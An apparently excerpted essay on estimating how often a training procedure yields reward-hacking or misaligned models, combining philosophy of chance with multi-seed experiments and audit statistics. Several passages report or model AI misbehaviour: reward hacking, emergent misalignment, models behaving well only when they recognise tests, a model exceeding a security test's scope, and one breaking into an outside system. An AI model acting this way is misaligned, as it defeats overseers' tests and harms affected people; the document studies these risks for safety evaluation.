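People who think probabilities are actual frequencies will reject premise 1, because on their view there is no tendency apart from the results. Defenders of the best-system account can agree that the procedure has a 0.7 chance of producing a hacking model, but they will reject premise 2 because that chance depends partly on later events. People who think probabilities are degrees of belief also reject premise 1, but they would still say that the process-level claim has the same truth value on every branch, since the speaker's confidence on Monday is also a fact about Monday.

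Determinists reject premise 3, and so does anyone who thinks a fixed seed on deterministic software has already settled the result. Todd accepts that the outcome is open but rejects premise 4, because he holds that the prediction is false on Monday whichever history comes about. Ockham accepts premises 1 to 4 but rejects premise 5, because he thinks a prediction can be true without being determinately true. Eagle's account of unsettled truth conflicts with premise 5 for the same reason.

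That leaves Łukasiewicz and Thomason, who can accept all five. MacFarlane can accept them on Monday, but if the model hacks, he will say on Tuesday that the prediction was true. So the strong conclusion depends on both a disputed theory of truth and the claim that the future is open.

### Confidence in a claim that is not true

The strong conclusion also conflicts with the most common use of a run probability, which is to decide how confident to be about the next model. Williams argues that anyone certain that a prediction is neither true nor false should have zero confidence in it.

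One of his arguments starts from the idea that beliefs should be as close to the truth as possible. A claim has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is not, and a belief's inaccuracy is the distance between the believer's confidence and that value. If the prediction is neither true nor false, "the model will hack" and "the model will not hack" both have the value 0. A forecaster who is 70% confident in the first and 30% confident in the second is off by 0.7 and 0.3, and would be more accurate with no confidence in either.

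Williams's other argument is that, if there are truth-value gaps, the sentence "the model will hack, but it is not true that it will" is inconsistent, because it could not be true as a whole. It should therefore have a probability of 0. A forecaster who is certain of the second half must then give the first half a probability of 0 too.

This result is very hard to accept. By the Principal Principle, someone who knows that the model has a 0.7 chance of hacking should be 70% confident that it will. They would pay up to about 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the model hacks, and up to about 30 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A person with no confidence in either outcome would have no reason to prefer one bet to the other.

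Williams considers whether our confidence could be about a useful fiction in which there is only one future. We would then be 70% confident that the model hacks *in the fiction*. But if this means that the model would hack if there were only one future, the problem returns, because the claim is false on David Lewis's theory of such conditionals. Worlds where the model hacks and worlds where it doesn't are equally similar to ours. Williams concludes that we should give up truth-value gaps for future contingents, but not necessarily the open future, since a prediction could be true or false while it is indeterminate which.

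Todd has a similar problem, since it is strange to be 70% confident in a claim one considers false. He admits that he doesn't really know how to solve it, and he argues that MacFarlane is no better off. Todd also accepts that on his view it makes no sense to wonder whether the model will hack, because the claim that it will is already false.

We can solve part of the problem by attaching the probabilities to histories instead of to the prediction. Then 0.7 is the combined weight of histories 1 and 2, whether or not "the model will hack" is true on Monday. We can use these weights to price a bet, because each history determines who gets paid. But they don't explain what it means to be 70% confident *that the model will hack*, which is how nearly everyone describes their attitude. Ockham and Eagle avoid this difficulty because they can say that the forecaster is 70% confident that the prediction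 is true. The difficulty is a good reason not to base the distinction between the two kinds of claim on premise 5.

### When the tendency has strength 1

If every branch from Monday ends in a hacking model, the outcome is not open. "The model will hack" is then determinately true, and even Todd accepts it. The two claims now have the same truth value, although they are still about different things.

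An outcome can have probability 1 without occurring on every branch. Suppose a run continues until the model finds a trick, and at each step it has a one-half chance of finding one. The probability that it never finds one is zero, but the tree still seems to contain an endless path on which it never does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar puzzle about the last day of life on Earth. On some theories, every unbroken path through the tree counts as a possible history, while on others we can leave out the path on which the last day never comes. The last day is then inevitable, even though no particular day has to be the last. Real training runs stop after a limited number of steps, so this problem doesn't arise for them.

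Even if the run probability is 0.999, the outcome is still open, so the supervaluationist must say that "the model will hack" is not true yet, just as if the probability were one half. Todd counts it as false. A forecaster can therefore learn very little about how likely a prediction is from whether it is determinately true.

### Procedures that do not exist yet or never run

Suppose that on Monday the developer has not yet designed next year's training procedure. In some possible futures the developer will choose a flawed checker, which gives each training run a 0.7 probability of producing a hacking model, and in others a strict one, which lowers that probability to 0.1. "Next year's procedure will tend to produce hacking models" is a claim about the training process, but it is also a future contingent, so it is as open on Monday as a prediction about a single model.

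The claim becomes a conditional if the speaker describes the procedure instead of identifying it as next year's, as in "Any run with this starting model, this checker and this update rule would have a 0.7 probability of producing a hacking model." If this conditional is true, it is true on every branch, including those where the developer chooses the strict checker and nobody ever carries out such a run. Premise 1 then becomes the claim that any such set-up would have the tendency.

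It is harder to say which model a run would have produced if nobody ever carries it out. Todd discusses a similar case, in which nobody offers a man called Curley a bribe that he would have been free to accept or refuse. Lewis allows that "he would have taken it" and "he would have refused it" are both false. Robert Stalnaker holds that either a world where Curley takes the bribe or one where he refuses it is closest to ours, but that it is indeterminate which. The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina thought that God knows what every free person would do in every situation.

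Ockham's view needs something like Molina's to cover training procedures that are never run. The actual future doesn't include the run, so nothing in it makes it true or false that the model would have hacked. As Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green pointed out, a theory that marks one possible future as the actual one, with a "thin red line", needs a separate line through every moment that could have happened but didn't.

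The process-level claim is only that the model would have had a 0.7 probability of hacking, which can be true even if there is no fact about whether the model would have hacked. Todd thinks that "he would probably have taken it" can be true when "he would have taken it" is false, although he admits that this leaves a puzzle about how "probably" combines with "would". A claim about the strength of a tendency at least avoids the wording that causes this puzzle.

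### Names for models that do not exist yet

Developers sometimes name a model before they train it. Suppose a company announces on Monday that its next model will be called Heron. "Heron will hack its reward" may fail to be true on Monday because Heron does not exist yet, a reason that has nothing to do with chance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "The first astronaut to go to Mars will have a unique experience", which may be about someone who has not been born. We can read it as a general claim that whoever first goes to Mars will have a unique experience. In the same way, "Heron will hack" can mean that whichever model the company trains next will hack. The name "Heron" is then short for a description, and we can evaluate the sentence on each branch of the tree as before.

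The sentence is more puzzling if "Heron" is supposed to name one particular model, because the three histories end in models with different weights and nothing on Monday connects the name to any one of them. Todd similarly argues that it can be true that some lottery ticket will win without it being true of any particular ticket that it will win. Belnap and his colleagues go further and argue that even "tomorrow" has no definite reference when the future branches, because each branch has its own tomorrow. On their view, a prediction about tomorrow is true or false only relative to a history.

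A model's name may not refer to anything yet, even if the outcome is already settled. If the developer has fixed the seed and uses deterministic software, it may be settled on Monday that the next model will hack, but there is still no model for "Heron" to name. People who want to test a prediction should therefore identify the model by a description, such as "the first model that this company releases after Monday", and say what happens to the prediction if the company never releases one.

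### The weaker conclusion

The outcome of one run does not make the process-level claim true or false. If the procedure has a run probability of 0.7, it has that probability whether or not the next model hacks. This weaker conclusion doesn't require an open future or a theory of truth. Thomason, Ockham, Todd and MacFarlane can all accept it, because they disagree only about the prediction.

A determinist can also accept the distinction between predictions about a training procedure and predictions about an individual model, because the share of seeds that lead to hacking models is the same whichever seed the developer picks. Even if "The next model will hack" is already true, the process-level claim is a separate claim with a different basis.

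The weaker conclusion holds even when the tendency has strength 1. If someone claims that every possible run produces a hacking model, a single clean model shows that the claim was already false before the run, because a clean model was possible then.

Someone who identifies the run probability with the actual frequency must reject the weaker conclusion, because in the example of ten runs, whether the frequency is 0.7 or 0.8 depends on the last model. On the best-system account, one run could in principle affect the probability, but it would hardly ever change the best summary of the world's whole history. On every other account, a training run can only provide evidence about a tendency the procedure had before the run began, and a single run provides very little evidence.

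## Measuring a procedure's tendencies by training many models

To estimate a run probability, researchers have to run the training procedure several times with different seeds and count the models that have the property. They seldom do this, because training is expensive. In 2021, most published work on BERT, a small language model from Google, relied on a few released copies. Sellam and colleagues warned that a result from one copy may not hold for the procedure that produced it.

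To test claims about the procedure, researchers trained BERT from scratch 25 times, varying the initial weights and the order of the data. One test measured gender bias. Each model had to identify whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about 60 occupations, and the researchers calculated how strongly its bias across occupations correlated with the actual share of women or men in each. Accuracy was about 62.6% for every training run, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

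Suppose a researcher reduces the bias of one model to 0.25 with some treatment, then trains a new model with the treatment from the start and measures 0.3. Bias varies so widely across seeds that the difference could easily come from the seed.

### Resampling models and test items together

Sellam and colleagues' method for handling this problem, the Multi-Bootstrap, estimates how much an average would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment with new seeds and new test items. It has five steps:

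1. Make a table with a column for each trained model and a row for each test item, and fill in each model's score on each item.
2. Draw columns at random until there are as many as in the original table, putting each one back after drawing it. Some models will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Draw rows in the same way.
4. Average the scores in the drawn rows and columns.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000. The spread of the resulting averages estimates the uncertainty in the original average.

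Drawing whole columns matters because all the scores in a column come from the same model. If one seed happens to produce a biased model, the bias affects that model's answers on many items. Treating 25 models' scores on 60 items as 1,500 independent observations would greatly overstate the evidence.

The same method can compare two procedures. Sellam and colleagues trained each of their 25 models a little further on text with male and female pronouns randomly swapped. Each new model was paired with its original, so they drew the same columns for both groups in each resample. The average bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and fewer than one in 500 resamples showed no reduction.

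They then compared the treated models with 25 new ones trained on the altered text from the beginning. The new models had a lower average correlation, 0.19 against 0.26, but the p-value was 0.13, so the difference could well be due to chance. The p-value dropped to 0.005 when they resampled only the models and to 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, so ignoring either source of uncertainty would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

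The Multi-Bootstrap can't help a researcher who has only one model, because step 2 then draws the same column every time and the calculated uncertainty leaves out all the variation between runs.

### Why more test prompts cannot replace more runs

Suppose researchers train R models and test each on its own random sample of m tasks. They average all the results to estimate the procedure's average behaviour rate. The variance of this estimate is

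B/R + W/(R × m)

B is the *between-run variance*, which measures how much the models' true behaviour rates differ. W is the *within-run variance*, which measures how much a single model's results differ from task to task, averaged over the models. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, roughly the typical size of the estimate's error.

With one run, the variance is B + W/m. Testing the model on more tasks shrinks W/m but leaves B unchanged. Even unlimited testing would only give the exact behaviour rate of that one model, which could still be far from the procedure's average.

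Procedures A and B, described earlier, both have an average hacking rate of 0.3. Under A, every model hacks at that rate, while under B, three models in ten always hack and the rest never do. Under a hypothetical third procedure, C, the models' hacking rates vary around an average of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The between-run variance is 0 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.04 for C. The within-run variance is 0.21 for A, 0 for B and 0.17 for C.

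| Experiment | Standard error for A | Standard error for B | Standard error for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 100 tasks | 0.046 | 0.458 | 0.204 |
| 1 run, 10,000 tasks | 0.005 | 0.458 | 0.200 |
| 10 runs, 10 tasks each | 0.046 | 0.145 | 0.075 |
| 10 runs, 1,000 tasks each | 0.005 | 0.145 | 0.063 |

For procedure C, testing one model a hundred times as much barely reduces the error, but spreading the original 100 tasks over ten models cuts it by almost two thirds. For procedure A, extra training runs make no difference. A researcher with only one model can't estimate the between-run variance and therefore can't tell whether the procedure resembles A or C.

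Researchers usually give every model the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be unusually easy to hack, all the measured rates will be too high, and training more models won't correct this. Sellam and colleagues' version of the formula therefore has one term that shrinks as the number of models grows and another that shrinks as the number of test items grows.

When each model has its own sample of tasks, we can calculate how to divide a fixed budget between training models and testing them. The best number of tasks per run is the square root of (W/B) × (cost of a run / cost of a task). If a run of procedure C costs as much as testing a million tasks, the best number is about 2,000. Beyond that, it is better to spend the money on training another model.

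### How many runs are enough

Suppose each model either has a property or doesn't, and each training run independently produces a model with the property with probability p. The probability that none of n models has the property is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none has it, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. For two runs, (1 − p)² = 0.05, so the bound is 1 − √0.05, or about 0.78. If every model has the property, the 95% lower bound is the value of p that satisfies pⁿ = 0.05.

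| Number of runs | Upper bound if no model has the property | Lower bound if every model has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 25 | 11% | 89% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |

Two clean models are thus compatible with a procedure that produces hacking models three quarters of the time. Researchers need 59 clean models in a row to get the upper bound on that rate below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%.

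Mixed results can be even less informative. If one of two models has the property, the corresponding bounds are 2.5% and 97.5%. Seven of ten models hacked in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93% for the run probability. This doesn't establish that most runs of their procedure produce hacking models, since a procedure with a run probability of one half would produce seven or more hacking models in ten runs about 17% of the time.

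These bounds also assume independent runs of the procedure being studied. Researchers often take one pretrained model and fine-tune it (train it further on a particular task) many times. A hundred models made this way are a hundred runs of fine-tuning but only one run of a procedure that includes pretraining. When several models are fine-tuned from each pretrained model, Sellam and colleagues recommend first averaging the results within each group, so that each pretrained model counts only once.

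### Overall scores are usually stable

Repeated runs usually get similar overall scores on tasks like those in training. Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that the remaining differences are mostly harmless. He trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, 60,000 times for each length of training. With the longest training, average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points.

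Jordan tested whether the best runs had produced better models by splitting the test images in half. The quarter of models with the highest scores on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, so their advantage came almost entirely from luck with particular images. Jordan estimates that the variance in the models' true accuracy was about a twentieth of the variance in their test scores.

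The models nevertheless disagreed about individual images. One image was classified correctly by 36.2% of them and another by 60.7%. Both were classified correctly by 21.8%, close to the 22.0% expected if the two results were independent. Such errors largely cancel out over thousands of images. A prediction of the next model's accuracy will therefore be close to right whatever the seed, but the best prediction about the first image, that the model will get it wrong, fails more than a third of the time.

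This matters for developers who train several models and release the one that hacks least on a test. If the models' scores differ only by chance, choosing the best one achieves almost nothing. Testing the chosen model again on new tasks would reveal this.

Jordan also identifies cases in which some runs do produce better models than others. When training was short, test scores varied much more than independent errors could explain. Fine-tuning a larger version of BERT was also unstable, and models differed substantially when the test data came from a different source than the training data. The last case is especially relevant to AI safety, because developers often want to know how a model will behave in situations its training did not cover.

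*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for language models trained from scratch. It compared models trained from ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size mostly had similar accuracy, but they often chose different answers to the same multiple-choice questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between models trained from different seeds was about 0.5.

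Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, with sudden jumps in prediction error and drops in accuracy. Both were among the ten largest models. This is only weak evidence that larger models are less stable, since two runs chosen at random from the 50 would both be models of the same size about 18% of the time. But someone who trained only one model of the largest size could have got an outlier and taken its low accuracy as typical.

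Van der Wal and colleagues found that statistics of the two runs' weights, such as their overall size and spread, became unusual long before the runs' accuracy fell. However, they could reliably predict a run's final accuracy only after at least 120,000 of its 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computing time.

### Behaviour outside the training data varies more

Models with nearly identical test scores can behave very differently on unfamiliar examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On examples like those in training, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93% of the time on average.

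The researchers then tested the models on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model will get this wrong if it labels the second sentence as implied whenever that sentence uses only words from the first. Accuracy on examples of this kind ranged from 0% to 66%. The models were fairly consistent on five of the test's six main categories, so the seed mattered mainly where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

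McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data about equally well, and that small differences between runs determine which one a model reaches. This agrees with the experiment by Feng and colleagues, in which the use of a polite phrase varied widely when nothing in the prompt determined it but hardly at all when something did. The suggestion is also a reason to expect reward hacking to vary between runs. If a checker gives the same reward to a correct program and a hard-coded one, the reward alone doesn't determine which kind the model learns to write, although other parts of the procedure may favour one.

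Some outcomes are so rare that they probably wouldn't appear in a small experiment. McCoy and colleagues cite a study of 5,000 networks in which most failed to combine learned operations in new ways but a few succeeded. An outcome that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 78% chance of not appearing in an experiment with 25 runs.

### Gradual changes can look sudden

Zhao and colleagues found two clusters of multiple-choice scores when exam questions made up 10% of the training data. Most models scored near zero when the share was 5%, and all 80 scored about as well as guessing or better when it was more than 20%. A model three times as large reached that level in every run with only 10% exam questions.

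The researchers also trained small models from scratch to add long numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size. They counted a model as successful if it scored above 20% on sums longer than those in training. The most common score jumped at a certain model size, but the share of successful models mostly rose gradually as the models grew.

Training only one model at each size can make a gradual rise in the probability of learning an ability look like a sudden jump. Suppose the probability that a training run produces the ability is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at four increasing sizes. If a researcher trains one model at each size, there is a 54% chance that the results will switch once, from failure to success. The researcher might conclude that the ability requires a certain size, although some runs at smaller sizes would produce it and some at larger sizes would not.

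Across 80 seeds, the distribution of prediction error on ordinary text had a single smooth peak, even though the exam results formed clusters. A developer who monitors only prediction error could conclude that all the runs had gone equally well.

In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from training data that fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and the other on word order. Most of the deeper models learned the grammatical rule and scored 100% on sentences that distinguished the two, but some learned the word-order rule and scored 0%. Shallower models mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. The deeper models each applied a rule more consistently but differed more from one another, so a deeper model isn't always easier to predict from its training procedure.

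### Misalignment across seeds

Researchers have repeated experiments on alignment much less often. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned 12 open models to write insecure code, using two seeds. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model to write secure code. They asked the models to complete 240 sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10 for alignment.

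Two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three with only one. The main results table lists the other seven as showing no effect, while the text counts six. A more detailed table explains the difference, since one of the seven, Llama-3.1-8B, has no result for the second seed. For the five affected models, the loss of alignment compared with secure-code training was as follows:

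| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The division into consistent and inconsistent models partly depends on the cut-off for significance. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed it with the first seed, at p = 0.051, and its effect was almost as large as Qwen3-235B's, which counted as consistent. The effect sizes suggest that all five procedures may tend to produce misalignment, in varying amounts.

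The effect was also larger with the second seed in all five models. If the seeds had unrelated effects on different models, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five only about one time in 16. This could be a coincidence, but the same seed may have affected several models in a similar way, for example by giving them the training examples in the same order. Their results would then not be independent.

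Two runs per model leave the run probability very uncertain. A procedure that produced misalignment in both runs could have a run probability as low as 22%, and one that produced it in neither could have a run probability as high as 78%. If the six unaffected models with two results share a single run probability, their 12 runs lower the upper bound to 22%, but nothing in the experiment justifies assuming that they do.

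Emergent misalignment was much more consistent when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead. All 12 became significantly less aligned. They attribute this to the overlap between medical advice and test prompts about safety and harm. The result fits the pattern in the BERT experiments, where runs agreed more closely about behaviour that the training data directly determined.

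Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found some stability. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. None of these schedules produced a meaningfully better-aligned model that had learned the financial task equally well. Apparent differences shrank as they collected more answers, much as Jordan's lucky models lost their advantage on new images. But this experiment used only one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule is not the same as repeating a procedure with many seeds.

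*Why2Speak* compared how often a model's decision changed when all of its written reasoning was replaced with filler text and when the reasoning was cut in half. A positive difference means that filler changed the decision more often, so the content of the reasoning mattered. In the three runs with models rewarded only for accuracy, the differences varied in sign: +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110.

Each of these results was statistically significant across many test examples, so someone with only the second model could have reported strong evidence for a negative effect. If we treat the three runs as the observations, the average is 0.029 with a standard error of about 0.053, so we can't tell whether the procedure's average effect is positive or negative. *Why2Speak* therefore recommends comparing reward objectives across runs rather than across test examples.

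### From small models to frontier models

All of these experiments used models much smaller than current frontier models or repeated only the last part of training. The largest models that van der Wal and colleagues mention from the earlier studies they compare with their own are ten versions of Llama-2-7B, each with seven billion weights. Pretraining many copies of a frontier model would cost far too much, so developers have to rely partly on smaller models.

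Small models are a good guide to some aspects of how larger models train. In *PolyPythias*, measures of how well models represented grammar and meaning followed nearly the same course at all five model sizes, with correlations of 0.94 or higher. This supports predictions about the general course of training, but it doesn't show that unwanted behaviour is equally common at every size.

Rates measured on small models may not hold for large ones. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment on insecure code, only models with at least 235 billion weights showed emergent misalignment with both seeds. A researcher who had tested 25 small models and found no misalignment could put a low upper bound on the rate of misalignment among small models, but no bound on the rate among large ones. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the size at which runs disagree depends on the task. Frontier models may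 all succeed on tasks that only some small models can do, but still differ from one another on harder tasks that every small model fails.

Developers can also pretrain one large model and repeat only the later stages, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with different seeds. This takes less compute and directly measures how much the results of those stages vary at full size. It can't measure the effect of starting from a different pretrained model, which may matter a great deal. Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers on top of each pretrained model in their test of gender bias, and much of the variation still came from pretraining.

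If a developer trains a frontier model only once and finds that it doesn't hack, this result alone is compatible with a run probability of up to 95%. Thousands of further tests can make the developer much more certain about that model, but to learn more about the procedure, the developer needs either more runs or evidence from related procedures and a reason to think those procedures have similar tendencies.

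## Reasoning from the procedure to one model and back

Someone who knows a procedure's run probability still has to decide how confident to be about one particular model. Lewis's Principal Principle is the usual rule for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* gives it as a formula:

C(p | Ch(p) = x and E) = x

Here p is a claim about the outcome of a chance process, such as "this run will yield a hacking model", and Ch(p) is its chance at the time. E is everything else the forecaster knows, and C is a reasonable forecaster's confidence in p, given the chance and E. A reasonable forecaster who knows that the chance of a hacking model is 0.7 is therefore 70% confident of getting one.

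The rule does not apply if E includes information that bears on the outcome other than through its chance. Philosophers call such information inadmissible evidence. The checker's code and the results of earlier runs are admissible, since they help a forecaster only by showing what the chance is. A test of the finished model is inadmissible because it reveals something about the outcome itself.

Once a run has finished, the chance that it produced a hacking model is 1 or 0. A forecaster who has learned nothing about the model should still keep their estimate at 70%, because the fact that the run has ended is not evidence for either result.

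Forecasters are usually unsure of the run probability too. Someone who thinks 0.9 and 0.5 are equally likely values should average them and be 70% confident that the first model will hack. If it does, 0.9 becomes the more likely value, and their confidence that the second model will hack rises to about 76%. Someone who knew from the start that the run probability was 0.7 would stay at 70%.

### The reference class problem

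The same model can be described as a product of outcome-based reinforcement learning, of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, of training with a certain checker, or of a run with a certain seed. Each description fits a different group of models, and the share of models that hack may differ between groups, so a forecaster has to decide which group's share to use.

Very broad groups contain plenty of data, but most of it comes from procedures unlike the one in question. If the description includes the seed and the software is deterministic, the share of hacking models is either 0 or 1, and the only way to learn which is to train the model. A common compromise is to use the narrowest group with enough data.

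This advice fails when two groups overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose 80 of 100 runs with a certain checker produced hacking models, and so did 20 of 100 runs from a certain starting model. Ten runs had both the checker and the starting model, but their records are lost. All ten could have produced hacking models, or none could have, and both totals would be the same. A forecaster estimating the rate for the combination needs some idea of how the checker and the starting model interact, such as whether the starting model ever tries the tricks that the checker accepts.

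A forecaster who has only a few runs of a procedure can combine them with experience from similar procedures. Suppose that experience suggests a run probability of about 0.7, and the forecaster gives it the same weight as ten runs of the exact procedure, seven of which produced hacking models. If three actual runs then all produce clean models, the combined estimate is 7 hacking models in 13 runs, or about 0.54. The weight of ten is a judgment about how closely the similar procedures resemble this one. With a weight of one hundred, the estimate would be about 0.68.

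The Principal Principle removes part of the problem of choosing which group of runs to forecast from. A forecaster who knows the chance of an outcome for this run, given all its settings, can ignore how often the outcome occurred in any broader group, because those records matter only as evidence about the chance. When the chance is unknown, the forecaster uses a group to estimate it.

Developers face this choice when they want a safety argument to cover models they have not trained. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes one such argument. Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible, and argued that this judgment also applied to future models within a specified scope. Defining that scope means choosing a reference class, and the argument can be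 no stronger than the reasons for thinking that the models in that class are alike.

### Updating on an audit

Suppose a developer audits the finished model with a test that flags 80% of hacking models and, by mistake, 10% of clean ones. Of 1,000 models from a procedure with a run probability of 0.7, about 700 hack and 300 are clean. The audit flags 560 of the hacking models and 30 of the clean ones, so the probability that a flagged model hacks is 560/590, or about 95%. It passes 140 hacking models and 270 clean ones, so the probability that a model that passes hacks is still 140/410, or about 34%.

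Odds give the same answer more quickly. Hacking models pass 20% of the time and clean ones 90% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds of hacking by 2/9. The odds start at 7 to 3 and fall to 14 to 27, which is 34% again. The factor of 2/9 depends only on the audit, and the starting odds depend only on the procedure. The same audit result can therefore justify very different conclusions:

| Run probability | Probability of hacking after a pass | Probability of hacking after a flag |
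|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 77% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 95% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 99% |

If the procedure rarely produces hacking models, most of the models the audit flags are false alarms. If it nearly always produces them, most of the models that pass the audit are hacking models.

The audit result is inadmissible evidence, so the Principal Principle in its original form gives no advice about it. The philosopher Ned Hall proposed a version that does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hall treats chance as an expert at judging how one claim bears on another. We should then match our confidence to the chance of the outcome *given our evidence*. If we treat the run and the audit as one chance set-up, the chance of a hacking model given a pass is 0.34, and that should be our confidence. (As Humphreys's paradox warns, this doesn't mean that passing an audit tends to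 make a model clean.)

Hall mainly wanted to repair a contradiction that undermining creates in the best-system account. Under the original principle, we should give a little confidence to a future that would undermine the 0.7 chance, even though that future can't happen if the chance is 0.7. Under Hall's version, the chance of that future given the evidence is zero, so the contradiction disappears. The two versions give practically the same number for a forecast about one training run.

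### When test results make the procedure irrelevant

With enough good tests, a forecaster can ignore the procedure. If a model hacks on 420 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from those it will face in use, its behaviour rate on such tasks is probably between 39% and 45%. This estimate would be almost the same whether the procedure's run probability was 0.1 or 0.9.

A few tests are much less informative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security challenge that the UK AI Security Institute set for Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. If every attempt carried the same 21% risk, a tester who stopped after five attempts would have had a 31% chance of missing this behaviour.

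Repeating an audit helps only if its errors vary between runs. In the worked example, passing the audit a second time would lower the probability of hacking from 34% to about 10% if the errors were independent, but would leave it at 34% if the audit always gave the same result for the same model.

Tests are least useful when a model can recognise them. Suppose half of the 700 hacking models behave well whenever they detect a test, so the audit flags them no more often than clean models. The audit then passes 385 hacking models and 270 clean ones, and a pass lowers the probability of hacking only from 70% to 59%. Unlimited testing of the same kind could expose all the other hacking models but would leave these 350 mixed with the 300 clean ones, so the probability could never fall below about 54%. To do better, the developer would need tests that the models don't recognise, or evidence about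 how often the procedure produces models that recognise tests.

Developers have reason to worry about this, since Fable 5.2 cheated far less on one task when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the company was about the sensitivity of the alignment tests, which the model's awareness of being evaluated might have reduced. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is also evidence about the model itself, and it comes from ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

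The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that awareness of evaluation undermines alignment tests most when a model is dangerously misaligned. The worked example supports this, since recognising a test changes nothing among clean models and all the damage to the audit comes from misaligned ones.

Training can also weaken a test by preparing the model for it. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks they report. A higher score isn't enough to tell, so someone has to look at what the training rewarded.

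### Selection among runs

Developers discard some runs and choose among saved copies of others, so a released model is not a random draw from everything they train. Forecasters can account for this by treating the selection rule as part of the procedure, but they also need to know how accurate the developer's tests are. The earlier figure of 0.17, for a developer who trains five models and releases a clean one if possible, assumed perfect tests. Suppose the developer instead uses the original audit, which catches 80% of hacking models, and releases the first model that passes. The probability that the released model hacks is then 34%, however many models the developer is willing to train, because extra runs only make it more likely that some model passes.

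This 34% already accounts for the audit, because under this rule every released model has passed it. Learning that the released model passed is therefore no reason to lower the figure further, and only a new test could change it.

Selection can even make a hidden problem more common. In the example where half of the hacking models recognise tests, the models that recognise tests make up 35% of all models trained but 48% of those that pass the audit. A developer who releases only models that pass is therefore more likely to release one that recognises tests than a developer who picks at random.

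Choosing among saved copies from a single run usually offers less protection than choosing among separate runs, because the copies share much of their training. If the model learned a hack early in the run, nearly all the copies may have it. But evidence about one copy may not hold for another. Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January 2026. How far this evidence applies to the released Opus 4.6 depends on what changed between the two versions.

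### What one hacking model shows about its procedure

Suppose a procedure has a run probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and both seem equally likely. The developer trains one model, and it hacks. This result is nine times more likely if the run probability is 0.9 than if it is 0.1, so the odds in favour of 0.9 rise from 1:1 to 9:1. This factor of 9 is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

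Like any argument from results to chances, this calculation relies on the Principal Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if frequencies were not evidence about chances, people could reasonably keep any opinion about a chance, no matter what happened.

The ratio of 9 to 1 is large only because the two hypotheses are so far apart. With run probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the same model would give a ratio of just 7 to 5. How much a forecaster can learn from one model therefore depends on how alike the procedure's runs are. Each row of this table starts with two equally likely run probabilities, except the last, where the forecaster knows the value. In every row, the forecaster's initial confidence that the next model will hack is 50%.

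| Possible run probabilities | Odds for the higher value after one hacking model | Confidence that the next model will hack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Certain | 100% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 82% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 7 to 3 | 58% |
| 0.5 | No alternative to compare | 50% |

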